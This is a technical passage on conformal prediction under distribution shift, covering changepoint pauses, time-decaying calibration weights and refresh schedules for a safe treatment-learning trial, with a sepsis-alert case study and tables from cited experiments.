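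Reweighting cannot explain the other version's success, because the old cases all have a true weight of zero. More likely, the learner had new outcomes. Avery and colleagues attribute the slightly higher violation rate after early changes to having only 100 points of new calibration data. Calibration data normally includes outcomes, although their description of Algorithm 3 mentions only unlabelled data. If these 100 points had outcomes, the experiment tested a new calibration set rather than reweighting. With 100 equally weighted cases and ε = 0.01, the margin is the highest of the 100 scores, so after an early change one case sets the margin for almost the whole run.

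The bound may also have become infinite. The learner would then have counted its new treatments as violations and returned to standard care, which keeps the violation rate low but teaches it nothing. The number of standard-care steps after the change could distinguish these explanations, but the violation rate cannot.

In both cases, the learner had correct weights by design, so the experiment does not test what happens when the alarm is late or the estimates are poor.

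### A sepsis alert in Michigan

The remaining assumption is that patients with the same covariates still respond in the same way. In 2020, a hospital paused a prediction model after a change that may have stopped it from working properly.

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that scores each patient from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A score of 6 or more triggered an alert. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee for such models, said nurses found the number of alerts untenable, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

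*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

The cause is less clear. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". That would be concept shift, since a fever that once suggested bacterial sepsis could now mean COVID-19. Wong and colleagues, more cautiously, point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. This left sicker patients on the wards, which would be covariate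 shift.

The cancellations alone do not explain the increase in alerts. If healthier patients had stayed away and nothing else had changed, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and their share would have risen to about 14%, not 21%. So either the hospitals admitted more patients of the kind that triggers alerts, or similar patients now scored higher. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown how many of the extra alerts were wrong. If the relation between fever and sepsis changed, weights based on covariates could not have corrected the model.

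People raised the alarm in this case, but a simple count of patients with alerts might have revealed the problem sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the daily share of patients with alerts was 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. It reached 11% in the week after the week of the first case, then 15%, then 21%.

During the pause, the hospital ran its baseline policy, which was doctors' usual practice, while the model seems to have kept running in the background without anyone acting on it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, had the model's scores for all adult hospitalizations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020. Running the model in the background provides more information for a sepsis alert than it would for the blood-pressure trial, because doctors can see whether a patient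 develops sepsis with or without an alert.

The pause may also have done patients little harm. Kamran and colleagues found that, over those two years, the scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis were no better than guessing, at 0.47 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the hospital had decommissioned the model, but its alerts later returned. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan used the alerts until it introduced a new version of the model. The study's data on that version begin in November 2024. The hospital had tuned the new version on its own past patients, and it kept the original running silently for comparison.

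### How long to pause

About 50 patients may be enough for weights based on age alone. If the inputs do not overlap or the relation has changed, the bound must be computed from new outcomes, and at ε = 0.01 a finite bound requires at least 99 of them. A trial that can recruit only 100 patients would then have at most one left for learning.

The designers can shorten the pause by accepting a higher miss rate, but this leaves a smaller allowance for counted violations. With n new cases and the highest score as the margin, the expected miss rate is 1/(n + 1). The table shows the tradeoff for a run of 100 learning steps at Avery and colleagues' settings, if the designers plan for the same miss rate throughout.

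| Patients in the pause | Miss rate | Target for counted violations (α′) | Clean steps needed to offset one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.091 | 31 |
| 49 | 2% | 0.082 | 45 |
| 32 | 3% | 0.072 | 82 |
| 24 | 4% | 0.063 | 395 |

Halving the pause to 49 patients is acceptable. With a pause of 24 patients, the learner has hardly any chance to recover from a violation during the run, and with fewer than 23 the per-step target is no longer positive.

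These miss rates are averages over possible pauses, and the rate after any one pause can be higher. With 99 new patients, there is a 14% chance that the highest score is low enough to give a true miss rate above 2%.

Longer pauses reduce this error slowly. Li considered a forecaster who knows the date of a change and recalibrates using only the forecast errors since then. If those errors are independent, the average distance between actual and promised coverage shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so halving the distance takes four times as many errors. Li proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even when given the date. In simulations with a large change, the coverage of this forecaster's 50th interval was on average 3.5 percentage points from its 90% target. The best of five methods that had only their own errors to indicate the change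 was 5.2 points away.

Li's intervals become finite after two cases, because Li takes an ordinary sample quantile and does not count the unknown score as plus infinity. A trial that copied this rule could resume almost immediately, but it would lose the guarantee. At ε = 0.01, the margin after two patients would be close to the higher of their two scores, and the next patient's score would exceed it about a third of the time.

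If the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, records from before the changepoint can shorten the pause. Hospital A's 200 calibration patients include 40 old patients, too few to give a finite bound for an old patient at Hospital B. Each old patient who gets standard care during the pause adds a record and reduces the weight each old patient needs. If the learner pools the two hospitals' records and weights them as one population, it needs about 70 old patients for a finite bound. A pause of about 43 patients would add the other 30.

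The trial also does not have to pause for every patient. The calibration set has 160 young patients, enough to compute a separate bound for them. If young patients at Hospital B respond as those at Hospital A did, the trial can continue to give them new treatments while older patients get standard care.

The learner can collect a new calibration set and still use a prediction model trained on older data. The method in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) calibrates on the most recent stretch of data and trains its model on all earlier data. After a concept shift, however, a model trained mostly on earlier patients may predict badly, and the resulting high margin would make the learner keep returning to standard care.

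### False alarms and repeated changes

A pause after a false alarm breaks no constraint if everyone gets standard care, but it wastes learning time. Suppose each pause lasts 43 patients. A rule that raises an alarm after three old patients in a row has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 patients at Hospital A, so it loses at least 20 patients' worth of learning on average. A rule that requires five in a row loses about one. The three-patient rule detects a real move to Hospital B about 10 patients sooner, which prevents between one and two failed bounds. When the evidence is weak, starting to re-estimate the weights without pausing, as WATCH does, loses less learning time.

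After a false alarm, Algorithm 3 still has its old scores, and the new weights should be close to equal. Discarding those scores would do more harm. In Li's simulations without a change, coverage missed its target by an average of 3.6 percentage points after an unnecessary restart, compared with 1.7 for a method that kept adjusting to its own errors. Li also proved, under mild conditions, that the error in the interval's width grows at most in proportion to the square root of the total number of cases divided by the number since the restart. With 500 old cases and 99 new ones, that square root is about 2.5.

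Frequent restarts also did worse than keeping the history on real data. Li recalibrated forecasts of US Treasury yields after each of 38 interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve. Most of these decisions changed the forecast errors only a little. Ten days after a decision, coverage was on average 12.8 percentage points from its target, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 points for the five methods that kept their history.

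In a trial with several real changes, each detection delay also uses up some of the error budget. In the age example, the budget can cover a total delay of about 26 patients, so with a delay of 17 patients per change it is enough for one change but not two.

Algorithm 3 does not check for another change during the observation steps. If one occurs, the new weights describe a mixture of two populations and may fit neither. Each change also takes up 60 patients, 17 for the delay and 43 for the pause. If the population changes more often than once every 60 patients, the learner can never try a new treatment with a valid bound.

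## Giving older calibration data less weight

Pausing works after a jump because the new population stays the same afterwards. If the mix of patients shifts slightly with each patient, the data collected during a pause start to go out of date as soon as the pause ends. The learner can instead keep adding baseline outcomes to the calibration set and give older records less weight.

### Three ways to forget

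Time-decaying weights depend on a record's age a, the number of steps since it was made. Exponential decay gives the record a weight of ρᵃ, where the decay factor ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.99, a record loses 1% of its weight at each step and has lost half of its original weight after 69 steps. A sliding window gives the newest m records a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. A learned monotone decay uses the weight exp(−g(a)), where g is estimated from data and never decreases with age. Exponential decay is the special case in which g is a straight line.

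Avery and colleagues suggest a learned decay for gradual drift and multiply it by the likelihood ratio:

wᵢ = exp(−g(t − tᵢ)) × P_test(xᵢ) / P_cal(xᵢ)

Here t is the present step and tᵢ is the step when record i was collected. The first factor gives older records less weight, whatever type of patient they describe. The second gives more weight to types of patient that are more common now than in the calibration set, no matter when they were treated. In their example, the investigators calculate the rate of drift from the appointment schedule before the search begins.

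### What a short memory costs

Suppose the hospital adds one baseline outcome at every step and already has a long history of them. The cases are independent, and their distribution moves by at most δ = 0.0001 in total variation distance per step. With exponential decay, the weights of the past records add up to ρ/(1 − ρ). The present case has a weight of 1, which brings the total to 1/(1 − ρ), or 100 when ρ is 0.99. The sums of the weights and of their squares then give

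effective sample size = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

The coverage-gap theorem of Barber and colleagues limits the loss of coverage. A record that is a steps old contributes its share of the weight times at most 2δa, because swapping two independent cases changes the distribution in two places. Averaged over the weights, a is ρ/(1 − ρ), or 99 steps when ρ is 0.99. Barber and colleagues round this up slightly:

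coverage loss ≤ 2δ / (1 − ρ)

| Decay factor | Effective sample size | Largest coverage loss | Present case's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.4 points | 5% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 2 points | 1% |
| 0.995 | 399 | 4 points | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 20 points | 0.1% |

Some papers define effective sample size differently. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) gives it as about 1/(1 − ρ), half the figure in the table.

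Under steady drift, a sliding window offers the same trade-off. A window of 199 records has an effective sample size of 199 and a largest loss of 2 points, the same as a decay factor of 0.99. The two methods differ after a jump. Once 100 new records have arrived, the old population still has 37% of the weight under exponential decay and 50% in the window. After 199 new records, the window contains no records from the old population, which still has 13% of the weight under exponential decay. That share falls below 1% only 459 steps after the jump.

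### Strict bounds need a long memory

The last column of the table matters because the present patient's unknown score enters the quantile as plus infinity. If that score has more than a share ε of the weight, the baseline bound is infinite. With one new record per step, its share is about 1 − ρ, so a finite bound requires

1 − ρ ≤ ε

A decay factor of 0.95 puts 5% of the weight at infinity. This exceeds ε = 0.01, so no new treatment can pass, and the learner has to fall back on standard care at every step, however long the trial lasts.

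A factor of 0.99 also fails because any real history is finite, so the past weights add up to slightly less than 99 and the present case's share stays slightly above 1%. The bound becomes finite after 138 records with a factor of 0.995, and after 105 with 0.999. A hospital that adds ten baseline outcomes per step could use a lower factor, such as 0.95, because the present case's share would be about 0.5%.

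Likelihood ratios tighten the condition for patients who have become more common. An old patient at Hospital B has a ratio of 3.5. If the ratios in the calibration set average 1, the decay factor must be at least 0.9971 for that patient's bound to be finite.

A strict bound therefore requires the learner to use old records, which limits how much drift it can tolerate. At δ = 0.0001, any factor above 0.99 allows a coverage loss of about 2 points or more, so the guarantee for a promised miss rate of 1% is no better than 3%. A sliding window reduces the largest loss to 1 point. A finite bound requires past weights that add up to 99, and no weight may exceed 1, so giving full weight to the latest 99 records meets this requirement with the newest data possible. The drawback is that the highest of those 99 scores sets the margin.

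These limits come from the additive theorem, which is loose when ε is small. Barber and colleagues' multiplicative limit also has a weighted version, which is much more favourable to decay. In the age example, the share of old patients rises steadily from 20% to 70% over 100 patients. Suppose the hospital somehow obtained a baseline outcome for every patient. With a promised miss rate of 1%, the multiplicative limit at the end of the drift is 3.5% for a calibration set from before the drift, 2.3% with a decay factor of 0.995, and 1.6% with a window of 99. The additive theorem allows a loss of about 50 percentage points even with the window.

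### Limiting the size of misses

Part of the difficulty comes from counting misses, since a single case at infinity is a whole miss. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, by Farinhas and colleagues, limits the average of a loss instead. The loss can be any bounded quantity that never grows as the bound is raised. Their theorem has the same form as that of Barber and colleagues:

average loss ≤ target + (B − A) × Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ)

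A and B are the smallest and largest possible losses, and Z and Zⁱ are the lists of cases before and after the swap. The method assumes the present case will have the largest loss, B, so the bound is finite only if B(1 − ρ) is below the target.

For blood pressure, the loss could be the number of mmHg by which the true baseline outcome exceeds the bound, capped at 20. With a decay factor of 0.99, the present case then adds 20/100, or 0.2 mmHg, to the estimated average. A target of 0.5 mmHg is feasible with this factor, although a miss rate of 1% is not. Drift of 0.0001 per step would add at most 0.4 mmHg. Unlike a violation rate, this loss also reflects the size of a miss. But the error budget of Avery and colleagues uses miss rates, so the designers would have to rework it.

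### Tests with a decay factor of 0.99

Barber and colleagues simulated sequences of 2,000 cases with four covariates and an outcome equal to a linear function of the covariates plus noise. In the first setting, nothing changed. In the second, the coefficients jumped after cases 500 and 1,500. In the third, they moved steadily from their first values to their last. The target coverage was 90%, and each case's weight was 0.99 to the power of its age. One version of the method applied the weights only to the scores, and another also used them to fit the prediction model.

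The table gives average coverage over 200 runs for split conformal prediction, the method behind the baseline bound, with the average interval width in brackets.

| Data | Equal weights | Decay for the scores | Decay for the scores and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.2% (3.34) | 91.5% (3.51) | 91.5% (3.56) |
| Two changepoints | 83.6% (6.04) | 89.3% (7.09) | 91.4% (4.33) |
| Steady drift | 83.9% (3.76) | 89.6% (4.43) | 91.4% (3.59) |

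Giving older data less weight did little harm when there was no change, and it restored most or all of the coverage lost after a change. Coverage was slightly above 90%, mostly because the present case's score is treated as infinite. Half of the cases were used for training, so only every second step produced a calibration case, and the present case had about 2% of the weight. Barber and colleagues prove that, without a change, coverage exceeds its target by less than the present case's share of the weight. At a target of 99%, the same weights would have made every interval infinite, so the experiment provides no direct evidence for a bound as strict as the trial's.

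Decaying only the scores restored coverage by widening the intervals, because the model still averaged over outdated relations. Chrétien and colleagues found the same when they repeated these settings and added four real data streams. With a model that never forgot, decaying the scores raised coverage after the changepoints from 84.4% to 89.1%, but the intervals were 72% wider than those of a benchmark that recomputed everything at each step. With a model that forgot, the intervals were within about 1% of the benchmark's width. They conclude that the methods differ because of whether the model forgets, not how the threshold is computed. That is true of the widths, but in their results decaying the scores also recovers most of the lost coverage.

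Avery and colleagues train their prediction model once, before the trial. Under concept drift, giving older calibration data less weight would therefore keep their bound valid mainly by raising it, which would return the learner to standard care more often. A model that also gave older data less weight would need some of the new baseline outcomes for training, leaving fewer for calibration.

Barber and colleagues also tested the methods on real data, starting with 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Coverage was 85.2% with equal weights, 89.0% with decaying weights on the scores, and 89.3% with decaying weights in the model too, which also gave the narrowest intervals. Equal weights failed mainly in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. When they shuffled the readings to remove any drift, coverage was between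 89.9% and 90.8% for all three methods.

Barber and colleagues used the second data set, which does not involve time, to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 US counties in 2020 from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone. They based the weights on how similar two counties had been in 2016 and scaled them to an effective sample size of about 100. Weighting raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% when the model used the weights as well. This removed about half of the shortfall or a little more, and the method would have given users no warning of the rest.

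Farinhas and colleagues adapted the simulations to the task of assigning several labels to each case, with a limit of 20% on the average share of correct labels missed. With equal weights, the average share missed was 24.6% with changepoints and 22.5% under drift. A decay factor of 0.99 lowered these shares to 19.6% and 18.2%.

### When a record's age is the wrong guide

In all of Barber and colleagues' simulations, the covariates had the same distribution throughout, and only their relation to the outcome changed, which is concept shift. The likelihood ratio was 1 for every data point, so weights based on inputs would have corrected nothing. Avery and colleagues exclude concept shift, and the case for decay is much weaker for the covariate drift they have in mind.

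Two 70-year-olds received standard care at Hospital A, one last month and one two years ago. If they have the same covariates and only the mix of patients is changing, their scores come from the same distribution, so the newer record is no more informative than the older one.

Tibshirani and colleagues show that independent cases satisfy weighted exchangeability even if each comes from a different distribution, provided that the ratios between the distributions are known. Under covariate shift, the exact weight of a record (the probability that it belongs to the present patient) depends on the record only through its covariates, so two records with the same covariates get the same weight, whatever their age. Decay therefore adds nothing and wastes data: a factor of 0.99 per record reduces 1,000 equally useful records to the equivalent of 199.

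Exact weights are harder to compute. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the simple ratio formula assumes all calibration cases come from one distribution. If the distribution differed at every collection date, the general formula, which Wang and Qiao restate, sums a term for every possible order of the records.

A shortcut is to compare the present mix of patients with the average mix over the calibration set. Suppose one calibration patient arrived when 20% of patients were old, another when 45% were old, and the present patient when 70% are. If exactly one of the three records describes an old patient, the exact calculation gives a 69% probability that the record is the present patient's, and the shortcut gives 71%. A classifier trained to distinguish new records from the pooled calibration records estimates the same ratio of present mix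 to average mix that the shortcut uses.

When changes repeat, a record's age can also be a misleading guide to its usefulness. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) studied the related problem of choosing a prediction model by how well it did in successive past periods. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and equal weights were slow to reflect this. In sixteen years of flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. Using only the latest period meant responding to changes that did not last, and equal weights did best once there were at least 250 flights a month. Weights that decayed at a rate fixed in advance were never the worst of the three choices. These results concern the choice of a model, not coverage, but a calibration set has the same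 problem, since last winter's records may be more useful in December than last summer's.

Decay helps when the ratio is unreliable. With hundreds of covariates, the classifier used to estimate the ratio can fail completely, while weights based on dates need no classifier. Decay also helps when the relation between inputs and outcomes drifts, because a recent 70-year-old's outcome is then a better guide than an earlier one's.

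### Counting one change twice

Avery and colleagues give no argument for multiplying the two factors, and under pure covariate drift the product corrects for the same change twice. Suppose the calibration set has 100 early records, 20 of them from old patients, and 100 recent ones, 60 of them from old patients. Old patients make up 40% of the whole set and 70% of present patients, so the ratios are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for old patients and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for young ones. Weighted by these ratios alone, old patients have 140 of the total weight of 200, which is the correct 70%.

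Now suppose the decay factor halves the weight of every early record. Most early records come from young patients, so this reduces young patients' total weight more than old patients'. Old patients now have 122.5 of the total weight of 162.5, or 75%, and the effective sample size falls from 145 to 123. In this example the error makes the bound too cautious, because old patients have larger scores. If the mix were drifting towards the young, the same error would make the bound too low.

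The designers can avoid double counting by applying the decay first and then estimating the ratio against the decayed calibration set. Halving the early records leaves the equivalent of 70 old and 80 young patients. The ratios become 1.5 and 0.5625, and the old again have 70% of the weight. In practice, the designers would give each calibration record its decayed weight when training the classifier. They could also divide by the patient mix at each record's collection date instead of the mix of the whole set. Either way, the decay favors recent outcomes among similar patients, a sensible precaution against concept drift, and the ratio determines the mix of patients.

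*PromptShift-CRC* (2026), a method for language models, bases its weights on prompt features and uses recency as a fallback. Its guarantee includes a drift penalty computed from the final weights.

Neither theorem covers the product as Avery and colleagues write it. The theorem for likelihood ratios requires exact ratios, which the decay distorts. The coverage-gap theorem requires that no calibration case outweigh the present one, and likelihood ratios can still break this condition when the decay is slow. Barber and colleagues leave weights that depend on both time and covariates for future work. Avery and colleagues mention only a decay factor when describing their drift experiment, so it is unclear whether the experiment tested the product.

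### Choosing the rate

The coverage-gap theorem is simplest when the designers choose the decay rate before seeing the calibration data. If nothing drifts, coverage then stays at the guaranteed level for any decay rate. A rate fitted to the calibration scores does not have this guarantee.

Choosing between bounds after computing them can raise the miss rate. Suppose nothing drifts, and the learner computes two bounds with a promised miss rate of 1%, one from the latest 99 records and one from the latest 199. Each bound alone misses 1% of the time. If the learner always uses the lower bound because it allows more new treatments, it misses 1.25% of the time. The rate rises because the lower bound tends to come from records that happened to contain few high scores.

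The designers can still estimate the rate from other data, such as the training records or the appointment schedule, and then freeze it. Barber and colleagues did something similar in the election test, where they treated the weights as fixed because these depended only on data from 2016.

Choosing the decay rate requires some idea of the drift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* counts this as a weakness and instead learns weights from current unlabelled cases. Barber and colleagues had already argued that qualitative knowledge is probably enough, because under gradual drift a geometric decay will probably keep the coverage gap small even if the exact rate is unknown. This is reasonable for 90% intervals, where any decay factor above 0.9 can give a finite bound, but 99% intervals leave much less room for error in choosing the factor.

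Farinhas and colleagues derive the shape of the decay by minimising the coverage gap minus a constant β times the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. If the distance from the present grows in proportion to a record's age, the solution is exponential decay. (Their printed solution multiplies the distance by β, but with the objective as they state it, the distance should be divided by β.) This justifies the exponential form but not any particular rate, which depends on the choice of β.

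A strict bound stays finite only if the forgetting factor is above 0.99, and the error budget at Avery and colleagues' settings requires an average coverage gap below about 0.033. The additive theorem can guarantee both only if the distribution moves by less than about 0.00017 per step. In the age example it moves by 0.005 per step, about 30 times that limit. The multiplicative limit of 2.3% for a factor of 0.995 would fit the error budget, but it assumes independent cases, an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes, and a new baseline outcome at every step.

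That last assumption is the hardest to meet, because a patient who receives a new treatment adds nothing to the calibration set. Without new records, decay cannot make the set more current, because all the old records lose weight at the same rate. Their relative weights stay the same, while the present case's share of the total weight grows. With 500 records collected one per step before the trial, a decay factor of 0.995 and ε = 0.01, the bound becomes infinite after about 122 patients.

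## Refreshing the calibration set on a schedule

Time-decaying weights can favour recent records only if the calibration set contains some. Avery and colleagues therefore combine these weights with refresh steps, in which a patient receives standard care and the outcome joins the calibration set.

### Ageing without new records

In this example, three calibration records are one, two and three steps old, and the decay factor is 0.9. The present case always has a weight of 1.

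| | Newest record | Middle record | Oldest record | Present case's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 29% |
| 10 steps later | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 54% |
| 20 steps later | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 77% |

The newest of the three records always has 37% of their combined weight, while the present case's share of the total weight keeps growing. Once the present case's share exceeds ε, the bound is infinite.

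This problem does not show up in the coverage guarantee. Barber and colleagues point out that if every calibration case has a weight of zero, the limit on the coverage gap is also zero, but the prediction interval contains every possible value. A calibration set that ages without new cases moves towards that extreme. The limit on its coverage gap shrinks, while the learner loses the ability to approve any new treatment.

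### One new treatment, one standard treatment

Avery and colleagues adapt their method to gradual drift in Algorithm 4. Before the trial, the learner observes incoming patients for T₀ steps to estimate the rate of drift. During the trial, it gives every other patient the treatment chosen by the safe search, computing the baseline bound and the constraint as usual. It gives the patients in between standard care, regardless of what the search would have chosen, and adds their records to the calibration set.

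The pseudocode computes the decaying weights and their sum once, before the loop over patients begins, although the weights depend on the current step. Followed literally, it would never reduce the weight of old records during the trial. It also computes the calibration scores before the loop and has no line that gives a new record a score or a weight.

An implementation can fix this cheaply. With decay alone, it needs a running total W of the calibration weights, which it updates after every patient:

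W ← ρ(W + 1) after a refresh step, and W ← ρW after any other step

The bound is finite at ε = 0.01 if W is at least 99. Likelihood ratios take more work because the learner must re-estimate them as the mix of patients changes.

Another open question is whether the refresh steps count towards the T steps of the violation limit. If they do, the limit protects the patients on new treatments less, as it does when paused patients count. If they don't, the limit covers only half of the patients. The trial would then need more than 132 patients before the proof applied, because at the experiments' settings the per-step target is positive only with more than 66 steps.

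### How often to refresh

Suppose the learner refreshes every k steps and has done so for a long time. Just before the next refresh, its records are about k, 2k, 3k and so on steps old. Their weights add up to ρᵏ/(1 − ρᵏ), and the present case brings the total to 1/(1 − ρᵏ). The present case's share is therefore about 1 − ρᵏ, and a finite bound requires

ρᵏ ≥ 1 − ε

With a refresh every second step and ε = 0.01, ρ must be at least about 0.995. The table gives the smallest possible decay factor for four schedules. The last column applies Barber and colleagues' theorem to independent cases whose distribution moves by 0.0001 per step.

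| Refresh | Steps left for learning | Smallest decay factor | Steps until a record's weight halves | Largest coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | None | 0.990 | 69 | 2 points |
| Every 2nd step | 50% | 0.995 | 138 | 4 points |
| Every 5th step | 80% | 0.998 | 345 | 10 points |
| Every 10th step | 90% | 0.999 | 690 | 20 points |

The first row is the case of one record per step from the discussion of decay. If a trial had to supply those records itself, it would have no patients left for new treatments.

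The effective sample size is 199 in every row because the bound requires the same number of baseline outcomes however slowly they arrive. Refreshing less often spreads those outcomes over a longer period. Refreshing every fifth step instead of every second gives the learner 1.6 times as many steps but makes the largest coverage loss 2.5 times as big. Refreshing every tenth step instead of every fifth gives the learner only an eighth more steps and doubles the largest loss.

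These figures describe a long run. In a short trial, the first calibration set keeps most of the weight. Suppose the hospital starts with 500 records from Hospital A, collected one per step, and the share of old patients then rises from 20% to 70% over 100 patients. With a decay factor of 0.995 and a refresh every second step, the 50 new records have only 26% of the calibration weight at the end. Old patients then make up 27% of the weighted set, up from 20%, although they are 70% of current patients. Using only the latest 99 records would raise this to about 32%. The refreshes would use half of the trial's learning steps, and likelihood ratios would still have to make most of the correction.

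Refreshing the calibration set improves those ratios more, because it adds the kind of patient the original set lacks. With 200 calibration patients, 40 of them old, the reweighted bound for an old patient becomes infinite at about patient 41. If every second patient gets standard care, the bound becomes infinite at about patient 64.

The designers can get the same benefit by giving standard care to every second *old* patient instead of every second patient. This adds just as many old patients' records but uses about 22 patients instead of 50. Old patients are as likely to get a new treatment as under strict alternation, and young patients are more likely to get one. Selecting by age does no harm if only the age mix is changing, since the weights correct for the age mix of the calibration set. However, the learner would not detect a change in how young patients respond to standard care.

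Refresh steps may be unnecessary where the baseline policy is already running elsewhere. A hospital usually treats many people with standard care outside the trial, and their results could update the calibration set without using any trial steps. But people who join a trial may differ from those who don't in ways the records do not show.

Outcomes can also be delayed. If a blood-pressure result arrives only after 20 more patients, the learner's newest information about standard care is always at least 20 steps old. With a refresh every second step, this delay raises the smallest decay factor only slightly, to 0.9954, but the older information matters more when drift is fast.

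### A drift test with a known rate

Avery and colleagues tested the alternating method on synthetic data whose covariates moved gradually from between 0 and 1 to between 4 and 5. A parameter γ set the speed of the shift, which was proportional to γ raised to the elapsed time. One version of the learner alternated with standard care and weighted its records by the same formula. The other ignored the drift and used the ordinary algorithm. The test used the same error limits and number of random seeds as the changepoint test.

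They conclude that coverage holds under drift when the weights are well specified. They plot the violation rate for different values of γ, but the text gives no numbers for either version, so readers can tell whether the rate was above or below the limit but not much about the size of the benefit.

The learner was also given γ. A hospital would have to estimate the rate of drift, and this experiment does not test what happens when the estimate is wrong. The corollary that covers Algorithm 4 also assumes correct weights, as it does for the pausing algorithm.

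The two versions differ both in their weights and in how often they give standard care. The adapted learner gives standard care on half of its steps, and those steps cannot break the constraint. If the violation rate covers all steps, a learner that broke the constraint on 18% of its new treatments would show a rate of 9% and appear to meet the 10% limit. A third version that alternated but weighted all records equally would have separated the effect of the weights from the effect of the extra standard care.

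The alternation does provide outcomes in this test that reweighting alone cannot. By the end of the drift, the old and new ranges no longer overlap, so only outcomes from refresh steps can give information about standard care in the new range.

### Updating weekly or after an alarm

A fixed schedule spends steps on standard care even when nothing has changed. The alternative is to refresh only after an alarm.

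In *Evaluation of Updating Strategies for Conformal Predictive Systems*, Werner, Carlsson and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on passenger numbers for one ferry route. Their system predicts a full probability distribution for each departure. They trained it on 712 departures from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020, when the pandemic cut passenger numbers sharply. To imitate a recovery, they placed the 2017 data after the 2020 data and treated it as 2021.

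Scheduled updates came after every seventh departure. The alarm went off when a conformal martingale reached 100, and the system then searched backwards for the longest recent stretch in which the martingale showed no change. Werner and colleagues ran everything with and without the number of bookings two weeks before departure, an input that makes the task much easier.

In the table, forecast error is the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the actual outcome. The calibration gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between promised and observed frequencies, calculated from the total of these differences over 101 probability levels. The two values are for the pandemic year and the simulated recovery.

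| Strategy | Forecast error, with bookings | Calibration gap, with bookings | Forecast error, without bookings | Calibration gap, without bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 13.6 | 6.9, 4.7 | 47.4 | 20.7, 1.7 |
| Calibration set weekly (latest 214) | 15.3 | 2.8, 1.7 | 48.8 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| Model and calibration set weekly (all data) | 12.6 | 5.1, 3.3 | 33.2 | 4.7, 2.3 |
| Model and calibration set weekly (latest 712) | 13.4 | 3.2, 3.2 | 33.5 | 4.3, 4.0 |
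| Calibration set after an alarm | 14.2 | 1.5, 3.7 | 41.2 | 8.7, 5.3 |
| Model and calibration set after an alarm | 13.1 | 4.2, 7.9 | 30.8 | 4.0, 11.2 |

Two of these strategies keep the prediction model fixed and replace only the calibration set, as Algorithm 4 does. Neither was better overall. With bookings, the alarm did better in the pandemic year and the weekly schedule did better in the recovery. Without bookings, the weekly schedule was better calibrated in the first year and the two were nearly equal in the second. The weekly schedule had larger forecast errors in both cases, perhaps partly because its model was trained only on the oldest 498 departures.

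Werner and colleagues also found that no approach was best overall, but they report that alarms achieved similar results with far fewer updates. For a ferry company, fewer updates mean less computing. The passenger count for each departure becomes known whether or not the system uses it. In the trial, however, each baseline outcome takes a step, including those that an alarm based on prediction errors would need.

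In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) allowed each system 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream and added a delay before each new model took effect. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule beat both kinds of alarm under sudden and gradual concept drift, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. Alarms did better only when the same two concepts kept alternating.

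An alarm that used a simple threshold on the error rate used up most of its retrainings on noise before the drift began. ADWIN, an alarm that compares the average error in two parts of a recent window, missed gradual drift and often left retrainings unused. When the model also learned from every new case, none of 54 comparisons showed a difference of practical importance. The baseline bound is closer to the setting without this continual learning, since its model stays fixed and most baseline outcomes never arrive.

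Grava and Vrins (2026) had better results with alarms in *Optimal Training of the Online Newton Algorithm based on Conformal CUSUM*. They simulated 500 streams of 2,000 steps in which the coefficients of a linear relation jumped once, at step 1,000. After a conformal CUSUM alarm, their method estimates when the change happened and retrains on the data since then, including data from before the alarm.

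| Method | Total squared error | Mean squared error after the change | Mean squared error in the first 100 steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reset | 74,652 | 74.2 | 134.7 |
| Reset after an ADWIN alarm | 8,219 | 7.8 | 75.6 |
| Gradual forgetting at an adaptive rate | 3,021 | 2.6 | 22.6 |
| Retrain after a conformal CUSUM alarm | 1,623 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Reset at the true changepoint | 1,038 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

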